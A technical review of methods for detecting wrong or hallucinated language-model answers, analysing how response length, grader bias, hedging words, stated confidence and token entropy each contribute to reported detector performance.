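In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much published detectors depend on ROUGE. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets, then graded the answers with both ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge.

Their headline drop of up to 45.9% comes from the most extreme case, perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower score, or 31% of the higher one. Averaged over the datasets, perplexity fell from 0.737 to 0.570 for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama, from 0.715 to 0.725. Semantic entropy was steadier, going from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

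The judge is more credible than ROUGE. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and found that 74% of those the judge had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE had marked wrong. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both graders probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary data.

They also tested simple length statistics under the judge, this time showing the models five example answers first. The mean AUROCs over the three datasets were:

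| Score | Answers sampled | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 10 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Length is still a real signal under better grading. Semantic entropy outperforms every length statistic on average, though average length comes within 0.02 of it for Mistral. The two strongest length statistics also need ten samples, so using them instead of semantic entropy saves only the step of grouping answers by meaning. The length of a single answer, which takes no extra computation, scores 0.10 below semantic entropy for Llama and 0.04 below it for Mistral.

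The results are worse for Eigenscore, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in the model's internal activations. For Mistral, it does no better than the length of one answer. Its scores also correlate strongly with length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. That doesn't prove Eigenscore measures only length, because any good detector will correlate with length wherever wrong answers are longer. But its developers would need to show that it provides information that a word count doesn't.

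Length may have done so much worse in the study by Santilli and colleagues, who also used judge models, because of the prompts. Their models had to answer in one brief, complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues also found that the usefulness of length depended on the prompt. Wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones when the prompt asked for concise answers, but the averages were almost identical when it asked for long ones, so length could no longer separate them.

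Accuracy in that experiment fell from 69.7% with the concise prompt to 60.4% with the long one. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that length contributes to errors, but a judge biased against long answers would produce the same drop.

### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems, since the grader only compares letters. But the grader also marks lucky guesses as right, which limits any signal's AUROC to the ceiling described in the previous section. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, that ceiling is 0.735.

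A score should be read relative to the ceiling. Agreement between repeated samples, usually the strongest signal in Althoubi's study, scored only 0.605 for this model. That is 45% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, though it is low on a scale that runs to 1. Agreement scored at least 0.094 below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test.

The formula for the ceiling assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling, which is true if the model does at least as well as chance on every question. But a tempting wrong option can push the model below chance, and the real ceiling is then higher than the formula gives. The calculated ceiling is best treated as an estimate, and as a reason not to compare AUROCs between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

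### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Bias can also enter before grading, when a benchmark's ready-made right and wrong answers differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer.

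The classifier used six features of the answer text: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. Its input did not include the questions. On held-out answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. Negation mattered most, and without the two negation features the AUROC fell to 0.592. Some of that signal is legitimate, because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "No". But a detector can use this pattern without any information about the facts.

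The problem is worse on other benchmarks. The same six features scored 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, they scored 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone. A length monitor that does well on HaluEval QA has mostly detected how the benchmark's creators wrote the false answers, so an operator can learn little from its score about how a deployed model makes mistakes.

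Namjoo and colleagues also showed that a detector with access to a model's internals can still learn style. They wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one and the true answer had the style of a typical false one. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, much as one trains an activation probe. With Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained on TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 27% of the reversed pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, from which they had removed the examples whose style most revealed the answer, raised this to 45%. Cleaning the training set produced a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine models.

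### Controls for a sound study

Exact match is the safest way to keep response length from affecting grades where the task allows it, but length can still have an effect. About 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses on GPQA-Diamond named none of the options, so Althoubi's grader marked them wrong. These responses tended to be long, which raised the Gemma models' length scores on multiple choice.

For free text, judge models are the best automatic option so far. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found that GPT-4 had the highest average agreement with human labels among the graders they compared. But judges aren't perfectly neutral; in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge model's errors had a correlation of 0.17 with the length of the text it was checking. Researchers should therefore compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. They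 can also average results over several judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using four roughly halved the random variation in a method's measured performance.

A new detector should beat a simple count of words or tokens on the same answers. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using length, confidence, question type and case category scored 0.858, while one using length alone scored 0.843. Without the length-only score, readers could easily credit the other three features with most of the result.

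One way to remove the effect of length is to compare only answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched true and false answers by length, after which length alone distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530, close to chance. Any detector that still worked on the matched answers had to be using something other than length.

The alternative is to *residualise on length*, or remove the part of a score that length predicts. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to uncertainty scores and output lengths, then subtracts the line's prediction from each score. Suppose the line predicts a score of 0.7 for a 50-token answer and 1.2 for a 100-token one. If the actual scores are 0.9 and 1.1, the residuals are +0.2 and −0.1, so the shorter answer is more uncertain for its length even though its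 raw score is lower.

A straight line may fit long reasoning traces badly, so Althoubi replaced scores and lengths with their ranks before removing the effect of length. As a check, he applied the method to length itself, and length's own score fell to exactly 0.500, the level of guessing. The correction can also reveal a signal that length was hiding. One activation probe rose from 0.466 to 0.510, though that is still close to guessing.

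Residuals show what a feature adds beyond length. If a model's wrong answers really are longer, its operator has no reason to remove length from a live monitor. Correcting for length is also reliable only when right and wrong answers overlap in length. On HaluEval they overlap only in the middle of the length range, so *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) treats its length-controlled results there as the least trustworthy of its three benchmarks.

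## Do hedging words mark wrong answers?

Expressions of doubt can appear in a language model's final answer, in its reasoning trace, or in its reply when asked how confident it is. Doubt in the final answer is a poor warning sign, because most wrong answers contain none. Doubt in the trace is more informative, but traces with many doubt words also tend to be long, so counting those words may add little information beyond the token count.

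### Hedging in the final answer

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each model got every question twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters sorted the answers by wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", but also any plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). Replies that only declined or asked for clarification didn't count as answers.

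The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference is statistically significant, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The three-level hedging scale predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56.

The low AUROC follows from the two hedging rates. A yes-or-no flag that catches a share $t$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones has

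$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

With $t = 0.247$ and $f = 0.111$, this gives an AUROC of 0.568. Hedging is more than twice as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, but AUROC depends on the difference between the two rates, which is small because both rates are low.

Hedging works no better as an alarm. The models attempted 1,169 answers and got about 518 wrong. A monitor that flagged every hedged answer would flag about 200, of which 128 were wrong, and miss the other 390 errors. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The questions were hard for the models, so a larger share of the alarms were correct than would be on easier questions. If the same hedging rates held for a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, 1,000 answers would produce about 12 correct alarms and 105 false ones.

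Hedging also did not indicate when a model was guessing what the question meant. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

The models may have hedged less in this experiment than they would in ordinary use, because the prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and they ran with little or no reasoning. The difficulty of deciding what counts as a hedge may also affect these rates. The raters agreed only moderately on their first attempt, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

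### Confidence stated on request

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids having to interpret words, and it usually works better than looking for hedging words. Stated confidence averaged about 0.70 to 0.73 for the large reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested, but Mason and Anand found models that were most confident in their fabrications.

The results vary a lot between models. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) asked seven reasoning models to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.918 on MMLU-Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's had an AUROC of 0.532 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

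On very hard questions, a model's stated confidence is almost meaningless as a probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got about 9% of Humanity's Last Exam right, yet their stated confidence was nearly 100%. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured calibration errors of 78.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Doubt words in the reasoning trace

Models express much more doubt in their traces than in their final answers. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the *hedging rate*, the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one expression from a fixed list. The median was about 10% on the mathematics problems of Omni-MATH and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

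Within each test, accuracy fell as the hedging rate rose, but the link was weak. On Omni-MATH the correlations were −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam they were −0.10 and −0.04, and the last could be due to chance. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The list of hedging words may partly explain the weak link, since it includes "should", "would" and "often", which are common in mathematical writing that expresses no doubt.

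Some individual words marked wrong answers much better. When a DeepSeek-R1 trace on Omni-MATH contained "guess", accuracy was 0.42 times the model's average, or about 30% instead of 72.5%. For Claude the factor was 0.80. "Stuck", "hard" and "complexity" were also associated with lower accuracy in both models and on both tests. No word marked right answers as reliably. The best candidate was "so", but the apparent increase in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

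Vanhoyweghen and colleagues turned this into a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five most harmful words. They scored the rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted with actual correctness and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a threshold on stated confidence.

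These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the words using results from both benchmarks. Some of the 25 words on their longer list also seem to mark the topic rather than the model's doubt. "Four", "positions" and "combination" are typical of counting problems, and both models did worst on discrete mathematics in Omni-MATH. A monitor built on such words would partly detect the kind of question, which is useful only while the kinds of questions stay the same.

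The study also measured mood by having OpenAI's o3-mini rate the most positive and most negative moments of each trace on a scale from −1 to 1. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone rose slightly, by about 0.1, and was lower on either side. There was no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. This measure takes far more compute than counting words, because a second model has to read every trace, and it gives a weaker signal.

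### Is a hedge count just a length count?

Althoubi tested whether doubt words help identify wrong answers once trace length is known, by counting expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the traces of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, close to the 0.868 for length. Residualising the count on length, which removes the part that length predicts, lowered its AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. For this model on this test, an operator who already knew the length would learn nothing more about whether an answer was wrong by counting hedges.

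The number of hedges per token gave an AUROC of 0.611. That doesn't contradict the residual score. If hedges become more frequent later in a trace, longer traces will have more hedges per token, and only the residual removes that effect of length.

Residualising can mislead, however. In a second case, Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the hedge count's score from 0.467 to 0.148. The drop probably reflects tied counts rather than showing that hedging more than expected for the length is a strong sign of a right answer. A chat model seldom hedges, so most of its counts tie at zero, and subtracting a length prediction from tied counts leaves length itself with the sign reversed. Length scored 0.893 for this model, so reversed length would score 0.107, which is close to 0.148.

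Some evidence from other tasks suggests that hedging words themselves mark wrong answers. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the traces of several reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about patterns in grids. With the puzzle, model and trace length held constant, traces that ended in a wrong answer had 0.43 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters, or about four more in a 10,000-character trace. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, failed traces instead had more repetition and a narrower vocabulary, though each model made only five to eight errors.

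Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, sorted 960 competition mathematics traces from a small Nemotron model into five groups by length. Within each group, the model recomputed the same numbers more often in wrong traces, which also tended to contain more phrases such as "can't be right". Explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces, but that figure is a raw count that doesn't control for length. Each group also mixes easy and hard problems. The results suggest that, after controlling for length, signs of a failing argument may be more closely linked to wrong answers than general words of doubt are.

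### SelfDoubt: doubt that the model did not check

A model that writes "maybe it's 12" is more likely to be right if it then substitutes 12 back into the equation than if it stops there. Pandey and colleagues built SelfDoubt on this difference. The method compares words that express doubt with words that indicate checking, in four steps.

1. **Find seed words.** The researchers asked four models, five times each, for words that people use when they are uncertain and words they use when testing an answer. They kept words that appeared in most runs of most models, then used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent meaning, to drop outliers and pick the ten most typical words for each list. "Possibly" and "perhaps" are on the doubt list, and "check" and "recheck" on the other.
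2. **Adapt the lists to each model.** They took 90 traces from the model they wanted to monitor and collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. The embedding model measured whether each phrase was closer in meaning to the doubt words or to the checking words. Phrases with a clear leaning joined the matching list.
3. **Compute the ratio.** For a new trace with $h$ hedging markers and $v$ checking markers, the *hedge-to-verify ratio* is

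$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and five checks scores 1 and so counts as less risky.

4. **Add stated confidence.** The model also reports a percentage. SelfDoubt rescales the ratio and the percentage to the same spread, reverses the sign of the ratio and adds the two. A higher total means that the answer is more likely to be right.

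These steps need no labelled answers, but they do need some judgement, because the researchers set the cut-offs in the second step by inspecting each model's phrases. Moving those cut-offs up or down by as much as half made the AUROC of the ratio alone vary over a range of 0.126, compared with 0.025 for the combined score.

Pandey and colleagues tested SelfDoubt on seven models and three benchmarks, BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which makes 21 runs. Four of the models gave full traces. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave only summaries. The mean AUROCs were:

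| Score | All runs | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

SelfDoubt beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. A harder baseline to beat is the sum of trace length and stated confidence, which needs no word lists. SelfDoubt led this baseline by 0.014 over all the runs, a difference that could be chance. Its lead was larger and statistically significant on full traces, but it was slightly behind on summaries, which may leave out much of the doubt expressed in the full trace.

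Across the 21 runs, 96.1% of the answers that followed traces with no hedging markers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. An operator could accept the answers that follow unhedged traces without further checks. The share of unhedged outputs varies widely by model, from 
53.3% of Claude's summaries to only 4.3% of Qwen3-4B's traces. Gemini produced only seven unhedged summaries in 775 attempts, and three of those seven answers were marked wrong.

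Pandey and colleagues also report a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. One annotator re-examined the 54 errors and attributed 46 of them to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. Nobody re-examined the 1,330 answers marked right, so the correction could only raise the figure. The uncorrected 96.1% is safer to use for planning.

### Does the ratio escape the length problem?

Dividing the number of hedges by the number of checks plus one removes part of the length effect, because both counts grow as a trace gets longer. If a trace with six hedges and two checks doubles in length and keeps the same mix, its ratio rises only from 2 to 2.4. But if the trace has no checks, the ratio equals the number of hedges, so it doubles too.

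The rule about traces without hedges is more easily confounded by trace length. Suppose a model hedges at random, an average of once every 500 tokens, whether or not it is right. A 200-token trace would then have a 67% chance of containing no hedge, and a 2,000-token trace a 2% chance. The rule would tend to select short traces, which are more often right anyway.

Pandey and colleagues did not residualise the ratio on length or compare traces of equal length, so they did not test the objection directly. Still, their results make it unlikely that the ratio is only a proxy for length. The ratio beat length in 15 of the 21 runs, sometimes by a wide margin. For Qwen3-14B on BBH, length was close to useless at 0.524, while the ratio reached 0.746. On GPQA-Diamond, however, length did better for four of the seven models.

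The two studies also tested mostly different kinds of question. Althoubi's hedge count lost its signal on open-ended mathematics, where length is so informative that other features can add little. SelfDoubt's tests all used mainly multiple-choice benchmarks, where length is less informative. The ratio probably adds some information beyond length on multiple-choice questions. We don't know whether it would on open-ended mathematics, and Althoubi's result is a reason to doubt it.

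### Reasoning training multiplies doubt

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than ordinary chat models, and most of the extra doubt doesn't separate good attempts from bad ones. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models on six benchmarks, three of them with images. They used GPT-4o to label each trace for nine behaviours, including whether it expressed doubt or confusion. Depending on the benchmark, 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' traces expressed doubt or confusion, compared with 4% to 28% of the other models' traces.

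The researchers computed each behaviour's *lift*, the accuracy of traces that show the behaviour minus the accuracy of those that don't. Expressed doubt had a lift of −13.9 percentage points in language models and −16.1 in models that also process images. Doubt was therefore a sign of error overall, and its lift stayed negative when the researchers compared only responses of similar complexity.

Expressed doubt no longer predicted wrong answers in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B when Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They had the model answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. Attempts with expressed doubt were no less accurate than attempts without it (a difference of +0.6 points, which could be chance), so doubt mostly indicated a hard question. In the ordinary chat version, attempts with expressed doubt were 9.4 points less accurate.

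The evidence for hedging words is weaker than the evidence for length, since wrong attempts are longer than correct ones at the same problem. One reason may be that Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether doubt was present. If a model expresses doubt in most of its traces, a yes-or-no label does little to distinguish them, but the amount of doubt might still matter, as it did in Wang's puzzles.

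Well-matched confidence had one of the highest lifts of the behaviours, at 79.6 points in language models. A trace shows it by sounding sure when its reasoning is strong and cautious when its reasoning is weak. A monitor can't use that figure, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it assigned the labels, and judging whether confidence matches the strength of an argument requires reading the argument. But the result explains why counting doubt words has limited value, since a word like "maybe" is informative only if the model writes it when its reasoning is weak.

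The extra doubt appears early in training. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of Olmo-3-7B that had learned from example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reasoning version expressed doubt in 33.1% of traces, compared with 1.0% for the chat version.

A prompt can have the same effect without any training. When the researchers prompted the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of MATH-500 traces with doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. A monitor that flagged any expression of doubt would then have flagged nearly every answer, although about four in five were right.

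## What do token entropy and log-probability reveal?

A model can write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without any hedge while giving Canberra and Sydney almost equal probability. Token entropy and log-probability reveal this uncertainty, which a count of doubt words would miss. On short factual answers, their AUROCs mostly fall between 0.65 and 0.90, well above the 0.56 for hedging in final answers. But they measure the model's confidence in the next token, which can be high even when the statement is false.

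### Doubt about facts and freedom of wording

Suppose a model always correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but can start its answer in four ways: "The" (probability 0.4), "Canberra" (0.3), "Australia's" (0.2) or "It" (0.1). The entropy of that first token is 1.28 nats, although all four openings lead to the right answer. A model that starts with the city's name and gives Canberra and Sydney equal probability has a lower entropy, 0.69 nats. A third model that wrongly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

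Moslonka and colleagues report that their detector raises false alarms when the model is uncertain about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer. Log-probability has the same weakness. As Braun and colleagues point out, many sentences can express the same conclusion, so the probability of any one sentence depends on its wording as well as on the model's confidence in the conclusion.

Entropy also depends on the long tail of unlikely tokens. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over 49,999 others. The entropy is 0.74 nats, slightly more than for an even choice between two tokens. They therefore also use $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. This is 0.05 when the model chooses the 0.95 token and 0.25, its maximum, for the even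 choice. Real tails are usually much thinner than this.

### Which tokens should count?

One way to reduce the wording problem is to measure only the token where the answer begins. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely candidates for the next token, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 and compute

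$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those candidates. An even choice between Canberra and Sydney scores 0.85, and complete certainty scores 1.

The test covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820. Agreement in meaning among ten extra sampled answers scored 0.793 but required about eleven times as much generation, and stated confidence scored 0.700. First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead over agreement in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the safer conclusion is that the two methods performed about equally well.

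They also carry much of the same information. Their correlation averaged 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Length explains little of the result, since it accounted for at most 6.5% of the variation in first-token confidence. Gabriel and Wang did not test mean entropy or the log-probability of the whole answer, so their study doesn't show that the first token works better than an average over the answer. The method also depends on short answers, because if a reply opens with "The capital of", the first token reflects a choice of wording.

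A reasoning trace has no single token to choose, so a monitor has to summarise thousands of them. Braun and colleagues compared several summaries on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. They also sorted outputs into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROCs within the groups, which removes most of the effect of length:

| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
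| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |

DeepConf combines the model's confidence over stretches of the trace. Without length matching, none of the summaries beats a token count. Mean entropy's score drops by only 0.014 after matching, so it contains information that length doesn't. Maximum entropy's score drops by 0.051, probably because a longer trace has more chances to produce one high value. These figures are averages, and results differ between models. At similar length, self-certainty scored 0.691 for Qwen3.5 but only 0.561 for Gemma 4.

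Semantic entropy needs ten samples and beats mean entropy by only 0.001 at similar length. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also found that a single generation can match methods that use many. They treat detection as a statistical test, with a score based on the whole distribution of entropies in a text, including its upper tail. They proved that the chance of detection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the text gets longer. This guarantee can apply only where false text has a different entropy distribution from true text, so it doesn't cover errors that look like normal confident answers.

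### Working from the top few probabilities

Moslonka and colleagues designed their *entropy production rate* (EPR) for interfaces that return only the top few probabilities. If $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at step $j$, that token contributes $s_{k,j} = -p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$ to the entropy. The rate adds up the top $K$ contributions at each step and averages over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

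$$\text{EPR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

The plain rate needs no labelled answers. A second version, the weighted EPR, learns from labelled answers how much each rank should count, and adds the largest contribution that each rank makes anywhere in the answer:

$$\text{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k s_{k,j} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}$$

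The weights $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ come from a logistic regression, so a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. The maximum terms preserve brief spikes that averaging would hide.

The AUROCs on TriviaQA, with the top 15 probabilities, were:

| Model | EPR | Weighted EPR | SelfCheckGPT, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.701 |
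| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.714 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.811 |

SelfCheckGPT, which measures how similar several answers to the same question are, took at least ten seconds per score, while the entropy calculations took about 80 microseconds. For Falcon-3-10B, performance stopped improving once the interface returned about eight to ten candidate tokens, so the few probabilities interfaces typically expose may be enough.

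The plain rate was weaker on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.625 to 0.682. It was better at detecting missing information. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had the models answer them with and without the relevant pages. The plain rate separated the two conditions with AUROCs from 0.731 to 0.910. This is encouraging for systems that look up documents before answering, but the test was small and covered only one report.

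### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

Averaging uncertainty over a reasoning trace discards the order in which it rises and falls. Grünefeld and colleagues kept some of that order by describing each trace with five numbers: the mean uncertainty in the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to the values, and how well that line fits. They did this for three measures of uncertainty about the next token and the same three about the model's eventual answer, and called the resulting 30 numbers an *uncertainty trace profile*.

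They then trained classifiers to predict from the profile whether the answer was right. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, logistic regression scored between 0.727 and 0.807, and self-certainty scored between 0.491 and 0.728. The comparison favours the profile, because its classifier learned from labelled traces by the same model on the same dataset, while self-certainty uses no labels.

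The full profile is not a surface feature because one of its three measures requires gradients, which show how the model's probabilities would respond to small changes in its weights. Half of the profile also depends on the final answer, so a monitor can't compute that half while the model is still generating the trace. A version that uses only next-token entropy takes less compute and scored 0.684 to 0.788 on GSM8K, so most of the signal is available without access to the weights.

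Next-token uncertainty alone already gave a best AUROC of 0.801 after 300 tokens. A monitor could therefore stop a bad attempt early and start a new one. But school mathematics problems often have short solutions, so 300 tokens may cover much of the trace for some models.

Wrong traces generally had higher next-token uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty usually fell less over the trace. The paper's discussion gives the opposite direction for the slope, but the abstract and detailed analysis both report the smaller fall. How closely uncertainty followed a straight line was related to correctness differently across models. In Llama 3.1, right traces followed a straight line more closely, while in the reasoning models wrong ones did.

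The results were much worse on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. The full profile scored 0.799 for Llama 3.1, but its scores for Llama 3.2 (0.550) and Qwen 2.5 (0.519) were close to guessing.

Peaks in uncertainty are also hard to interpret on their own. In one wrong answer about rolling a die, Qwen 3 took "how much more likely" to mean a ratio instead of a difference. The uncertainty signal rose there to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks in both this trace and a correct one were at the start and at the "Final Answer" heading, where no error occurred.

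### Entropy on questions with no answer

Mason and Anand tested whether entropy could detect fabrication. They gave the same 200 questions to each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half were factual questions with known answers. The other half had no answer the model could know, because they were about invented people, events and citations, or private or future facts. Over the 800 responses, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757, while no single text feature exceeded 0.70.

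That AUROC measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not right answers from wrong ones. If a model correctly replies that it has no record of Dr Yamamoto's study, the response still belongs to the unanswerable group. Mason and Anand note that such refusals have low entropy, like confident correct answers. The signal would therefore weaken as models learned to refuse more often.

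The comparison with text also understates how useful length would be in ordinary use. Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of right and wrong responses within each category of question so that a monitor couldn't use length to tell them apart. This is a sensible control for finding out what entropy adds.

Much of the signal seems to come from the question. The four models' entropies on the same questions had an average rank correlation of 0.762, so questions that produced high entropy in one model tended to do so in the others. Entropy may help an operator decide which questions need checking, but not choose between two answers to the same question. A test of five other models used only the top five probabilities. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, and the correlation between models fell to 0.36.

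The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication. One figure shows high entropy on plausible fabrications, while the caption of another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy than real ones. An operator would therefore have to use labelled examples to establish the direction before relying on entropy as a monitor.

For citations, Mason and Anand report that the pattern clearly reverses, with invented references having lower entropy than real ones. A model can produce "Smith et al., 2024" fluently because the format is familiar, whereas a real reference depends on particular names and dates that it may have learned only partially. A monitor that flags high entropy would flag the real references first. The size of this effect is uncertain because the question set has 25 prompts about invented citations and no matching category of real ones. Their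 remedy is to look up the reference.

### Does the impossibility proof favour entropy over text?

Mason and Anand present entropy as a way around the limits they prove for text. Their first theorem compares two possible worlds. In world A, Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study exists, and the honest response $r$ reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such study, and the honest response is to abstain, written $\bot$. The model receives only the question $q$, so its probabilities over responses, $\pi(\cdot \mid q)$, are the same in both worlds. If honesty means giving the right response with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, then it requires

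$$\pi(r \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ in world A}, \qquad \pi(\bot \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ in world B}$$

Because $\pi$ is the same in both worlds, it must meet both conditions. The two probabilities then add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, so no such model can exist.

The second theorem covers models that can look up documents and learn from a supervisor's rewards. Suppose checking $r$ takes more resources than the supervisor has in either world. The supervisor then sees the same unverified text in both and gives the same reward, so training changes the model in the same way. The model therefore can't learn to answer in world A and abstain in world B. Adding more judges doesn't help if each receives only what the previous one passed on.

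The proof checker Lean confirms that these conclusions follow from the definitions, but the second theorem assumes that the supervisor's observations are identical.

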